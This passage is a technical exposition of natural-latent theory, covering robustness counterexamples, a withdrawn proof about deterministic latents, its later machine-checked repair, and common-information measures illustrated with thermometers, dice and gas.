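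Two networks can make almost identical predictions and still have very different representations. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of networks that favour the same answer to every input but arrange their vectors differently. Lengthening the answer vectors makes both networks more confident, so the KL divergence between them approaches zero, while the input vectors stay as different as before. This failure is worse than the one in the channel example, where the divergence stays at 50 bits. Some image classifiers they trained also performed about equally well but had quite different representations. They then defined a distance based on how log-probabilities vary across inputs and answers, which is also sensitive to disagreements about very unlikely answers, and proved that networks close in this distance must have similar representations. There is no equivalent theorem yet for natural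 latents that solves the channel problem.

### Choosing a sturdier latent

Another fix keeps KL divergence but changes the latent. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes how to build a latent from any distribution by replacing each observable with a fresh random draw from its distribution given all the others. With three batches of 500 rolls of a biased die, for example, you would estimate the bias from two batches and use it to generate a new third batch, then do the same for the other two. Resampling should preserve the information that the batches share and replace everything else with fresh noise. The latent is the full set of redrawn observables, written $X'$.

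The post proves that if any good natural latent exists, the errors of $X'$ are at most a constant multiple of that latent's errors. In a numerical check on 24 noisy measurements of one quantity, $X'$ had a redundancy error of 2.131 bits, compared with 2.139 bits for the quantity itself. The proof needs at least three observables, so it doesn't cover the channel.

In July 2024 Wentworth added a bound to the post on tiny mixtures. If Alice and Bob each build a resampling latent over the same $n$ observables, then

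$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim P_{\text{Alice}}}\, D\big(P_{\text{Alice}}(X' \mid X)\,\|\,P_{\text{Bob}}(X' \mid X)\big) \;\le\; n\, D\big(P_{\text{Alice}}\,\|\,P_{\text{Bob}}\big)$$

This holds because there are $n$ redraws, and the agents' average disagreement about one observable given the rest can't exceed their disagreement about all of them together. For the channel, the bound is $2 \times 50 = 100$ bits. The actual figure is also 100, because Alice and Bob agree completely about each string taken alone.

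They therefore produce the latent from the observables by fairly similar rules. But the two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about the channel, so this doesn't restore the theorem Wentworth wanted. The bound's factor of $n$ is another weakness, and Wentworth called the bound "mediocre". For an image with a million pixels, a one-bit disagreement between the agents would allow a million-bit disagreement about the latent. Treating the image as two halves would cut this to two bits.

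### Latents that survive a change of odds

Alice and Bob consider the same two hypotheses and differ only in the odds they give them. A theorem from August 2024, in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, applies to this kind of disagreement. Suppose an agent's distribution is a weighted mixture of several others, $P = \sum_j \alpha_j P_j$. If a latent is natural under the mixture to within $\varepsilon$, and small changes in the weights don't affect its error, then it is natural under each $P_j$ to within $\varepsilon/\alpha_j$. For redundancy, the proof doesn't even need the condition about changing the weights. The mixture's error is at least the weighted average of the separate errors $\varepsilon_j$, so

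$$\varepsilon \ge \sum_j \alpha_j \varepsilon_j \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \varepsilon_j \le \varepsilon/\alpha_j.$$

A comment on the post gives the example of a trading firm that averages several models of share prices. In the average, a latent called "market factors" accounts for the connections between prices. If it keeps doing so as the firm changes the weights, every model must take market factors into account. If one of the models just output random prices, market factors would stop accounting for the connections when the firm gave that model more weight.

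The bound doesn't help for the channel. Alice's latent has an error of $2^{-30}$ bits and she gives the noise hypothesis a weight of $2^{-50}$, so the latent's error under that hypothesis could be as large as $2^{-30}/2^{-50} = 2^{20}$, or about a million bits. The error is that large, because the output of a broken channel reveals nothing about the message. A latent can therefore have a tiny average error and still fail completely in an unlikely case. At even odds, Alice's latent and Bob's would each have an error of about half a million bits.

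But a different latent, $\Lambda^*$, is natural for both Alice and Bob. It is the message if the input and output match, and blank if they don't. When the strings match, $\Lambda^*$ contains everything they share, and when they don't, they share practically nothing, so it mediates almost perfectly whatever the odds of a match. Someone who sees only the input is unsure about $\Lambda^*$ only because they don't know whether the channel copied the input. That uncertainty is at most one bit, and about $2^{-44}$ bits for Alice and Bob. The errors are therefore smaller than those of the latents in the counterexample. Alice and Bob still disagree about the content of $\Lambda^*$, since Alice expects a million-bit message and Bob expects a blank.

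The same construction works for any list of $k$ hypotheses that each have a natural latent. The combined latent records which hypothesis is true and the value of that hypothesis's latent. This adds at most $\log_2 k$ bits to the average redundancy error, or about 10 bits for a thousand hypotheses. Agents can therefore share a latent even if they assign very different odds to the hypotheses, provided they consider the same ones.

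### Replacing predictions with data

Wentworth also considered building the theory around a single true distribution that both agents try to learn. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* goes further and states its theorem without probability distributions. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised predictor that considers every program that could have produced its data and favours the shorter ones. The post is about how two of them, a customer and a bartender, could agree on what "one of those" means when the customer points at an unfamiliar drink.

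Here the observables are particular strings of data, and so are the latents. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. A latent mediates if it forms a nearly shortest description of the whole dataset when combined with a separate remainder for each observable. It is redundant if, for each observable alone, the latent plus some remainder is a nearly shortest description. If $\Lambda$ mediates to within $\varepsilon$ bits and $\Lambda'$ is redundant to within $\varepsilon'$ bits, then

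$$K(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le O\big(\varepsilon + \varepsilon' + \log K(x)\big),$$

which means that a short program can compute $\Lambda'$ from $\Lambda$.

The agents' expectations about the channel no longer matter much. If both inductors see a million random bits copied exactly, both can use the message as a natural latent. If they see two unrelated strings, neither will have much to put in a natural latent. An inductor that assigned copying a very low probability might need an extra 50 bits to describe the copying, but this would add only about 50 bits to $\varepsilon$.

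The theorem requires the inductors to see the same data, already divided into the same pieces, and to use the same programming language with the same background knowledge. These requirements replace the assumption of identical predictions but are hardly easier to meet. The theorem is also hard to apply to a real system, because no program can compute $K$ in general and the bound contains an unspecified constant.

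### Is the counterexample a problem?

Some readers thought that a good theory should allow such sudden changes. One commenter on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* imagined two rival theories of brain activity and a short paper reporting a decisive experiment. In that case, a few bits of evidence from the paper could rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. Another compared the counterexample to a phase change.

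They are right that Bob should change his mind quickly. After he sees 100 output bits that match the input, his odds on copying should rise from about $2^{-50}$ to $2^{50}$. But he doesn't need a new latent, because $\Lambda^*$ works before and after the update. One commenter suggested that people do something similar, keeping a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis and weighing which set applies. If a small disagreement can give two agents different concepts, that may be a correct description of minds, but it removes the guarantee that made the theory attractive for alignment.

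The other objection is that realistic agents don't disagree as Alice and Bob do. One commenter doubted that training two agents on somewhat different data would have this effect. This seems right for any channel that both have used, since 100 bits out of a million would settle the question. The disagreement can last only where at least one of them lacks that evidence.

The size of the disagreement is not unusual, however. KL divergence adds up over a text, so two language models that differ by an average of 0.01 bits per token are 50 bits apart over 5,000 tokens. Alice and Bob are strange because all 50 bits concern a single question. Fehlauer and colleagues found that disagreement between their models was uneven, but their measurements don't show whether it ever came from rival hypotheses like Alice's and Bob's.

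### A human and a more capable AI

One reader of *Natural Latents* said that a theorem for approximate agreement would guarantee an approximate translation between a superintelligence's concepts and human ones wherever the superintelligence predicted some part of the world only slightly better than people do. Wentworth conceded in 2025 that the theorems "aren't always robust" when predictions agree only approximately, though he pointed to the Solomonoff version as one way around the problem.

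He expected the same difficulty with the plan to have an AI system gather evidence while a person reads the value of a concept from its latents. The mediation and redundancy errors are averages over everything the person thought possible beforehand, so the guarantee is weakest when the system discovers something the person thought very unlikely. If the person gave that discovery a probability of $2^{-50}$, the errors in that case could be up to $2^{50}$ times larger than the average.

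A combined latent like $\Lambda^*$ could still work if the system is only better at judging between hypotheses that people already have. But a more capable system may think of hypotheses that no person has considered. Bob could share $\Lambda^*$ with Alice because he had at least considered that the channel might copy its input. Someone who had never considered this would have no latent for the message, and the Solomonoff version wouldn't help unless that person had also seen the system's data.

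## The withdrawn proof about deterministic latents

The translation theorem covers only latents that you can work out almost exactly from each observable alone. Many useful variables don't meet this condition. For example, Carol's flips never give the exact bias of her coin. But a batch of 1,000 flips gives about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and a second batch adds only about half a bit, so one batch is nearly as informative as two.

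Wentworth and Lorell therefore have two versions of the redundancy condition. The version behind the translation theorem, $H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \varepsilon$, defines a deterministic natural latent. For a stochastic natural latent, each observable only has to give almost as much information about the latent as the two give together:

$$I(\Lambda; X_2 \mid X_1) \le \varepsilon, \qquad I(\Lambda; X_1 \mid X_2) \le \varepsilon$$

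Both kinds of latent must also mediate between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Every deterministic natural latent is a stochastic one, because $X_2$ can't remove more uncertainty about $\Lambda$ than remains once $X_1$ is known.

The converse fails because a stochastic latent can include unrelated noise. In the postcard example, suppose Alice's latent is the city together with the result of a private coin toss. Either card reveals the city and neither contains information about the toss, so the second card adds nothing to what the first reveals about her latent. The city and the toss together are therefore a stochastic natural latent. But if Bob's latent is only the city, he can't recover the toss from it. This is why the March 2025 version of *Natural Latents*, which used stochastic latents, could guarantee a translation only up to independent noise. A deterministic latent, the stricter kind introduced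 in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, can contain almost no noise.

### The $500 question

On 21 April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too. The deterministic latent's errors had to be at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic latent's errors, with the same multiple for every distribution.

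The problem is easy when the errors are exactly zero, because the label of the connected piece in the graph of possible values is then a deterministic natural latent. In the postcard example, this means dropping the coin toss and keeping the city. Small errors make the problem much harder, because a little noise can connect all the pieces.

Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in their August 2025 post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and a reader illustrated it with an example. The temperature affects whether your mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. Once you know the temperature, you can learn nothing about either one from the other, and once you've seen the mirror, you can learn little more about the temperature from your skin. You then know whether the temperature is in the range where mirrors fog, though not its exact value, and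 that coarser variable is the deterministic latent. Another reader noted that this works only if mirrors fog at about the same temperatures that cause goose pimples.

The fixed multiple makes the question difficult, because some deterministic latent always exists if you tolerate large errors. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* describes two that are always available. A constant is perfectly redundant, and its mediation error is the mutual information between the observables. A copy of one observable mediates perfectly, but the other observable may not fully determine it. For the two bad phone lines, the constant has an error of 0.32 bits and the copy 0.68, so the constant is better. The copy would be better if the reports agreed more than about 89% of the time.

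These two are not enough in general. Suppose two strings have the same first million bits, and each continues with its own million random bits. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but the constant and both copies each have an error of a million bits.

A positive answer would also help with experiments. According to the August post, stochastic latents are fairly easy to look for in data, since you only need to find three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. If the conjecture is true, finding such a triple means a latent with the cleaner translation guarantee also exists.

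### The August 2025 proof

The proof had two stages. The first replaced the latent's value with a new one drawn at random from the latent's distribution given one observable. The new latent depends on that observable alone, so it satisfies one redundancy condition exactly. Wentworth and Lorell argued in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, also from August 2025, that the other redundancy error would grow at most ninefold.

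In the second stage, they adjusted the redrawn latent until they could not reduce any of its errors without increasing another. They showed that some of such a latent's values are interchangeable, and that merging them makes the latent an exact function of the chosen observable. They published the full argument on 22 August and closed the bounty.

The factor of nine came from geometry. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour, so one can't simply add up the steps from one distribution to another. But when two distributions $P$ and $Q$ are close enough,

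$$D(P\,\|\,Q) \approx 2\sum_x \left(\sqrt{P(x)} - \sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2$$

(with natural logarithms), and the sum is an ordinary squared distance. Three steps of length $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ cover a distance of at most $3\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so the squared distance is at most $9\varepsilon$.

To justify working only with small errors, Wentworth and Lorell replaced the latent with one that only rarely shows its value and is otherwise blank. This shrinks every error by the same factor, so any counterexample could be turned into one with tiny errors. Ruling out counterexamples with tiny errors would therefore rule out all counterexamples.

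### Why the step fails

In mid-October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that the trick and the approximation don't work together. The approximation requires the ratio of $P(x)$ to $Q(x)$ to be close to 1. Blanking out the latent makes both probabilities small but doesn't change their ratio. If an outcome has probability $z$ under $P$ and a millionth of that under $Q$, the true divergence is about 6.4 times the approximate one, however small $z$ is. The discrepancy grows without limit as the ratio becomes more extreme.

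An example with two smoke alarms shows how this can break the ninefold bound. The second alarm goes off with a tiny probability $p$. When it does, the first goes off half the time, and the first never goes off alone. Suppose the latent is whether the first alarm goes off. The only error is the uncertainty that remains about the first alarm once we know whether the second went off. This is one bit when the second goes off and zero otherwise, so it averages $p$ bits.

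Now redraw the latent from the second alarm. Whenever that alarm goes off, a fresh coin toss decides whether the latent is "on". With probability $p/4$, the latent is now "on" while the first alarm is silent. Someone who had heard only the silence would have thought this nearly impossible, but someone who had also heard the second alarm would have given it even odds. The first alarm is therefore a much worse guide to the new latent than the second, and the new redundancy error is about

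$$p\left(\tfrac14 \log_2 \tfrac1p + 0.36\right) \text{ bits.}$$

If $p = 2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion, this is more than ten times the original error, and the ratio keeps rising as $p$ falls. (The theorem assumed that every combination has some probability, but giving the missing combinations a minute probability barely changes these numbers.)

Before the redraw, the latent was never "on" while the first alarm was silent. The original errors are averages weighted by how often each case occurs, so this case added nothing to them. The redraw makes the case possible, and the penalty for a single bad prediction under KL divergence has no upper limit. A small average error under one distribution therefore doesn't guarantee a small average error under another.

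The example breaks the redrawing step but not the conjecture, since the original latent was already deterministic with an error of only $p$ bits.

### How the error escaped notice

Wentworth and Lorell had tested the redrawing theorem numerically. In the worst case they reported, the new error was about four times the sum of the two original errors, and they expected the proven limit of nine could be lowered to about four. They also found some violations in distributions with nearly all the probability on one outcome, but attributed these to rounding errors. This was a reasonable guess, because ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits and the calculation depends on tiny differences.

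Gillen and Harwood first made the same guess. They had checked the proof carefully and were confident of every step, so when a violation appeared, one of them spent a full day looking for a bug in the code. They then repeated the calculation with software that can carry as many digits as needed, and the ratio still came out above ten. They found the faulty step only after that. With Lorell's help, they strengthened the counterexamples until the ratio had no upper limit, using probabilities as small as $10^{-91}$. They recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026) that the more precise software also had a bug, which occasionally dropped digits, and that they eventually switched to another program.

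A calculation of an extreme case exposed the mistake. It was precise enough to rule out numerical error, and the faulty step was then found by checking the proof against that case. Rereading the proof wasn't enough, since two careful readers had accepted it. Experiments on brains or neural networks couldn't realistically have exposed the mistake either. The theorem covered every possible distribution, so it could be false even if every real system tested satisfied the bound. A violation would also be almost impossible to measure. In the alarm example, the ratio exceeds nine only if the second alarm goes off less than about once in 25 billion trials.

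### What survived in the September paper

Wentworth and Lorell's main paper, *Natural Latents*, is dated 5 September 2025, after the August proof but before the flaw was found. They had known for some time that deterministic latents gave cleaner theorems, but had kept to stochastic ones because they feared that deterministic latents would leave out too many real cases. The proof seemed to remove this worry, so they rewrote the paper around deterministic latents, believing that this lost no generality.

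All of the paper's theorems still hold, including both directions of the translation theorem, because none of their proofs redraws a latent. But after October, someone who found a good stochastic latent in a real system could no longer assume that the theorems applied to anything in that system.

Wentworth and Lorell initially feared that the counterexample was more serious. Within days of confirming it, they thought there was a more than 80% chance that it was a fatal flaw in a large part of their theory.

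### Replacing KL divergence

On 31 October 2025 Lorell published a replacement for the redrawing theorem that measures errors by Jensen–Shannon divergence. To compare two distributions $U$ and $V$, this measure takes their average, $M = (U+V)/2$, and compares each of them with it:

$$JS(U,V) = \tfrac12 D(U\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D(V\,\|\,M)$$

Suppose a fair coin decides whether to draw a sample from $U$ or from $V$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between $U$ and $V$ is the information that the sample gives about the coin, so it can't exceed one bit. Its square root satisfies the triangle inequality exactly.

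Call the original redundancy errors $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ and the mediation error $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$, and redraw the latent from $X_1$. The first redundancy error becomes zero, and the other two errors are at most

$$\left(2\sqrt{\varepsilon_1} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_2}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(2\sqrt{\varepsilon_1} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{med}}}\right)^2.$$

Neither can exceed $5(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_{\text{med}})$.

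The first of these bounds comes from adding the distances between four distributions in sequence. The first distribution has the latent redrawn from $X_1$. The second is the original distribution, which is $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1}$ from the first. The third has the latent redrawn from $X_2$ and is $\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}$ from the original. The fourth has the latent redrawn from $X_1$ and then from $X_2$. It is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1}$ from the third, because redrawing from $X_2$ turns the first distribution into the fourth and the original into the third, and applying the same redraw to two distributions can't increase the distance between them. Squaring the sum of the three distances gives the bound.

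With this measure, the redraw slightly reduces the error for the alarms, from about $0.31p$ bits to $0.28p$ bits, however rare the alarms are.

The ceiling that makes the measure well behaved also makes it less informative, because a latent that fails to account for a million bits of dependence still has an error of at most one bit. The existing proofs also require the divergences of independent parts to add up, which Jensen–Shannon divergences don't do. Lorell was unsure whether to switch the whole theory to the new measure, and wanted a principled reason for choosing any measure of error. The theorem repaired only the first stage of the August proof, so the bounty question remained open.

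### A machine-checked answer

In January 2026 Gillen and Harwood still thought the conjecture was true. Across many distributions of two binary observables, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one, and searches with three-valued observables found no higher ratio. They had failed to prove the conjecture, but suggested that an automated theorem prover might prove it within a year or two.

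Seven months later, on 11 August 2026, Lorell published a proof written with the help of large language models. It is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. The errors are the original ones, measured by KL divergence. The deterministic theorems therefore apply about as widely as Wentworth and Lorell believed in September 2025, though with a constant far larger than nine. A reader has since proved a version for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

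A proof in Lean can't contain a hidden bad approximation, as the August proof did, but it could still prove a slightly different statement from the one intended. Another researcher, who had independently written the conjecture in Lean before Lorell's announcement, provided a good check by confirming that the new proof also established that version.

The theorem limits only the sum of the errors. Sometimes every deterministic latent that mediates at least as well as the stochastic one has much larger redundancy errors. In the example of the bad phone lines, a latent that shows Alice's report 1% of the time and is otherwise blank has redundancy errors totaling 0.007 bits and mediates very slightly better than a constant. Any deterministic latent that mediates as well has redundancy errors of at least 0.68 bits, about a hundred times as much. Showing the report less often can make this ratio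 arbitrarily large.

The best constant for the sum is still unknown. Later proofs have lowered the upper bound from 1,771 to 96, and another shows that the constant must be at least 1.948, so the earlier numerical searches had missed the worst cases. The exact value matters for applications. The bias of Carol's coin has a total stochastic error of about one bit over her two batches of flips, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 96 bits. But the batches share only 3.9 bits of information, so a constant latent already does better. Carol would learn something new from the theorem only if its constant were below about four.

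## How much two noisy views can share

Carol's second batch of 1,000 flips gives her about half a bit of information about her coin's bias that the first batch didn't. This redundancy error stays at about half a bit with longer batches. A better latent than the bias can lower it, but only by introducing some mediation error.

Two measures of "common information" from the 1970s explain why. Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, introduce them with two sets of pictures, one of airplanes and one of unicorns, all against a blue sky. Intuitively, the two sets share the sky, so their common information should be the number of bits needed to describe it. Mutual information also gives a number of bits, but there may be no variable, like the sky, that consists of exactly those bits.

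### What both observers can work out

Suppose Alice sees only $X_1$ and Bob sees only $X_2$. The Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the largest variable that each of them can compute with certainty from their own observation:

$$C_{GK}(X_1;X_2) = \max H(f_1(X_1)) \quad \text{where } f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) \text{ with probability 1}$$

This variable is the largest exactly redundant latent, the label of the connected piece in the graph of possible values. For the two postcards, it is the city. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (2023) explains that the measure is zero unless the table of joint probabilities splits into separate blocks.

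A little noise is enough to join the blocks. Suppose Alice has a random bit and Bob has a perfect copy of it. Their Gács–Körner common information and mutual information are both 1 bit. Now suppose a fresh coin flip replaces Bob's copy 1% of the time. The two bits still match 99.5% of the time, and their mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits. But every combination of values is now possible, so their Gács–Körner common information falls to zero.

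Alice and Bob could try collecting a long sequence of such bits and accepting a tiny chance of disagreement. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) describes Gács and Körner's proof that this doesn't increase the number of bits per pair on which they can reliably agree. That number is still zero unless their observations have a noiseless part in common. Error-correcting codes can't help, because Alice and Bob aren't allowed to communicate and neither knows which bits the noise has changed.

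### What it takes to explain the agreement

Wyner's measure starts from mediation instead. The Wyner common information is the smallest amount of information about the observables that an exact mediator can carry:

$$C_W(X_1;X_2) = \min I(\Lambda; X_1, X_2) \quad \text{where } I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) = 0$$

*On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (Sula and Gastpar, 2019) reproduces Wyner's formula for a pair of noisy bits. For the two bad phone lines, the formula gives a minimum of 0.74 bits, and the referee's coin flip is the latent that achieves it. The two reports share only 0.32 bits, so any latent that explains their agreement must carry more than twice as much information as they share.

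The three quantities always come in the same order:

$$C_{GK} \;\le\; I(X_1;X_2) \;\le\; C_W$$

The first inequality holds because anything Alice and Bob can both compute is information each has about the other's observation. The second holds because all the information shared by $X_1$ and $X_2$ must pass through the mediator.

| Observables | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
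| A bit and its perfect copy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with the copy replaced 1% of the time | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| The same, with the copy replaced 10% of the time | 0 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Reports over the two bad phone lines | 0 | 0.32 | 0.74 |

An exact natural latent exists only if all three quantities are equal, as in the first row. A natural latent is redundant, so its entropy is at most $C_{GK}$. It also mediates, so its entropy is at least $C_W$. Since the mutual information is at least $C_{GK}$ and at most $C_W$, both bounds can hold only if all three are equal.

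The converse also holds. Let $\Lambda$ be the largest redundant latent. Each observable determines $\Lambda$, so the mutual information splits into two parts:

$$I(X_1;X_2) = H(\Lambda) + I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

If $H(\Lambda)$ already equals the mutual information, the last term is zero. Then $\Lambda$ mediates as well, which makes it natural.

### Adding up the errors

Noise rules out almost every exact natural latent, so the useful question is how small the errors can be. The redundancy errors here are the stochastic ones, $I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)$ and $I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)$, which measure how much information each observable adds about the latent once the other is known.

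The chain rule for mutual information gives a simple formula for their sum. According to the chain rule, the information that two variables together give about a third is what the first gives plus what the second adds. The information that both observables give about $\Lambda$ is therefore $I(\Lambda;X_2) + I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)$, which means

$$I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2) = I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2) - I(\Lambda;X_2).$$

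We can also split the information that $\Lambda$ and $X_1$ together give about $X_2$, starting with either variable:

$$I(X_1;X_2) + I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1) = I(\Lambda;X_2) + I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

Solving this for the second redundancy error and adding the first makes $I(\Lambda;X_2)$ cancel:

$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 = I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2) - I(X_1;X_2) + \varepsilon_{\text{med}}$$

This sum rule holds for any latent and any distribution, provided the quantities are finite. In the phone example, the flip mediates exactly and carries 0.74 bits about the reports, which share 0.32 bits. Its redundancy errors therefore add up to the difference, 0.42 bits, or 0.21 bits for each report.

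The redundancy errors of any exact mediator add up to at least $C_W - I(X_1;X_2)$. When noise replaces the copied bit 1% of the time, no informative latent is exactly redundant, but the best exact mediator has redundancy errors of only 0.02 bits each. The collapse of the Gács–Körner measure therefore looks less serious, because the theory of natural latents can tolerate errors of that size.

If we accept a mediation error of up to $\gamma$ bits, the least total redundancy error is $C_\gamma - I(X_1;X_2) + \gamma$, where $C_\gamma$ is the least information that a latent with this mediation error can carry. Wyner proposed this relaxed version of his measure, but it is hard to calculate. *Common Information Components Analysis* (2020) reports that no explicit formula is known for most distributions, including a pair of noisy bits. So even for the two phone lines, we know the best possible errors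 at exact mediation but not the full trade-off. Sula and Gastpar found the formula for Gaussian variables, which follow the bell curve both separately and in combination.

### Two thermometers in a garden

Suppose two thermometers hang in the same garden. The noon temperature varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3°C, and each thermometer adds its own independent error with a standard deviation of 1°C. If all of these are Gaussian, the correlation between the two readings is $\rho = 9/(9+1) = 0.9$.

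The readings have a mutual information of

$$I = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{1-\rho^2} = 1.20 \text{ bits.}$$

Their Gács–Körner common information is zero, as it is for any Gaussian pair that isn't perfectly correlated. Their Wyner common information is

$$C_W = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho} = 2.12 \text{ bits,}$$

and the true temperature is a mediator of this minimal size. By the sum rule, its redundancy errors add up to 0.93 bits, or 0.46 bits per thermometer.

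To lower the redundancy error, we can use a latent that leaves the readings with some correlation $r$ between 0 and $\rho$. Its mediation error is $\gamma = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{1-r^2}$, and Sula and Gastpar's theorem says that the least information it can carry is

$$C_\gamma = \tfrac12\log_2\left(\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1-r}{1+r}\right).$$

When we put this into the sum rule, most of the factors cancel and the least total redundancy error is $\log_2\frac{1+\rho}{1+r}$. The larger of the two redundancy errors is therefore at least

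$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1+\rho}{1+r}.$$

The minimum is over every latent, Gaussian or not. Sula and Gastpar also construct a latent that reaches it, with equal errors for the two views. In the garden, this latent is like a well-calibrated weather forecast, and the true temperature differs from it by a random amount. A rougher forecast explains less of the agreement between the thermometers, but the second reading adds less information about the forecast beyond what the first provides.

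| Typical error of the forecast | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error per thermometer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C (the true temperature) | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.65°C | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 0.95°C | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2.4°C | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| 3°C (no information) | 1.20 | 0 |

The redundancy error falls fastest when the first small part of the agreement is left unexplained. Leaving 0.07 bits unexplained lowers the error by about 40%. A very rough forecast has a redundancy error of only 0.02 bits and still explains more than a fifth of the agreement.

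The two kinds of error are equal when $r = \rho/(1+\rho)$, and here both are 0.18 bits. Any latent over these thermometers has at least one error that large.

When two views overlap less, an exact mediator has less shared information to explain. At a correlation of 0.5, the readings share 0.21 bits, which is less than the true temperature's redundancy error of 0.29 bits for each thermometer.

### Why better thermometers don't help

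When the latent mediates exactly between the two views, the redundancy error per view is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\rho)$. This error rises as the views become more alike, so less noisy thermometers increase it slightly. It approaches half a bit as $\rho$ approaches 1.

With the original thermometers, one reading leaves a standard deviation of about 0.95°C in the temperature estimate, and the second reduces it to 0.69°C. With thermometers ten times as precise, the standard deviation is about 0.1°C after one reading and 0.07°C after both. The second reading nearly halves the variance in both cases, and halving the variance of a Gaussian provides half a bit of information, however small the variance already is.

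If the thermometers were perfect, the first reading would give the exact temperature and the second would add nothing. The error therefore drops from nearly half a bit to zero at $\rho = 1$. The best balanced error rises to about 0.21 bits as $\rho$ approaches 1, then also drops to zero when the views are identical.

The noisy copied bit has no such jump, and its redundancy errors shrink smoothly to zero as the noise disappears. The reason, given in *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014), is that for variables with a fixed, finite set of values, a small change in the probabilities changes Wyner's measure only slightly, although the Gács–Körner measure can jump. A continuous quantity such as temperature is different because it always has further decimal places, and two imperfect views will disagree about some of them. The half bit therefore comes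 from sharing a precise quantity, and doesn't apply to every concept. It might be one reason languages and genomes use discrete symbols, though this is speculation.

### The biased die and the box of gas

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell consider 1,000 rolls of a biased die and treat the first 500 and the last 500 as the two observables. They conclude that the bias is an approximate natural latent between the two batches, because the rolls are independent given the bias and both batches should give approximately the same estimate of it.

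The bias mediates exactly, but the redundancy error in bits doesn't shrink as the batches grow, even though the estimates get closer together. A second batch of equal size doubles the data and roughly halves the variance of the estimate. For a coin, whose bias is a single number, this adds about half a bit of information about the bias. The bias of a six-sided die consists of five independent numbers, so the error is about 2.5 bits. If every bias of the die is equally likely beforehand, 500 rolls give about 15 bits of information about it, and the next 500 add 2.5. With half a million rolls in each batch, the first batch gives about 40 bits and the second still adds 2.5.

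As with Carol's coin, no number of rolls gives the exact bias, so the example works only if we use the stochastic condition or round the bias off. *Natural Latents: The Math* considers using the observed frequencies of the six faces as the latent instead of the bias. This fails because anyone who knows the exact frequencies and all but one of the rolls can work out the missing roll. The post warns that most of the subtle mistakes in using natural latents come from details like the last few digits of the frequencies.

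The same thing happens with Carol's two batches if her latent is the exact number of heads in all 2,000 flips. Once she knows this total, the number of heads in the first batch gives her the number in the second. The batches then share about 5 bits of information, more than the 3.9 bits they share without it. Knowing the bias instead would make the batches independent, even though the total gives a close estimate of the bias.

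Even the temperature of a gas has a half-bit error. Suppose each chunk contains $10^{20}$ molecules, about as many as a few cubic centimetres of air. One chunk determines the temperature to about one part in ten billion, and adding a second chunk of the same size halves the variance. If we round the temperature a thousand times more coarsely than one chunk can measure it, the rounded values from the two chunks are almost always the same, and the redundancy error falls to a few thousandths of a bit. But both chunks also determine some of the discarded digits, which leaves a mediation error of about 7 bits.

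### Does half a bit matter?

The two chunks of gas share about 30 bits of information about the temperature, so half a bit is less than 2% of what they share and concerns roughly the tenth significant digit, which hardly anyone cares about. Wentworth and Lorell anticipated this sort of objection in *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, arguing that a latent that approximately satisfies the conditions captures approximately all and only the shared information. This is a good reply for a precise quantity with a lot of redundancy.

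But it changes what "approximately" can mean. The theorems state their errors in bits, and for a noisy Gaussian quantity neither error becomes negligible, however much data there is. Long runs of coin flips should behave in nearly the same way. Only the errors' share of the total information shrinks, and it shrinks slowly. For the die it is about 17% after 500 rolls per batch and 6% after half a million. A theorem that holds to within a bit is therefore useful for a concept that carries 30 bits but nearly useless for one that carries a single bit.

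Many everyday concepts carry only a few bits, but most of them don't need to explain everything that two views share. "Hot" works much like a bit that records whether a gas is above 50°C. Two decent thermometers will disagree about that bit only when the temperature is close to 50°C, but the bit leaves much of the agreement between their readings unexplained. If most words are like this, they should be easy to translate even though they aren't natural latents.

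Two people with different views can still have exactly the same concept. Alice and Bob can mean the same thing by "temperature" while each is unsure what the temperature is, and if they compare readings, they can agree on an estimate. As with the coin flip and the phone lines, the redundancy error limits only what Alice can guarantee without knowing more about how Bob thinks.

### Losing features one at a time

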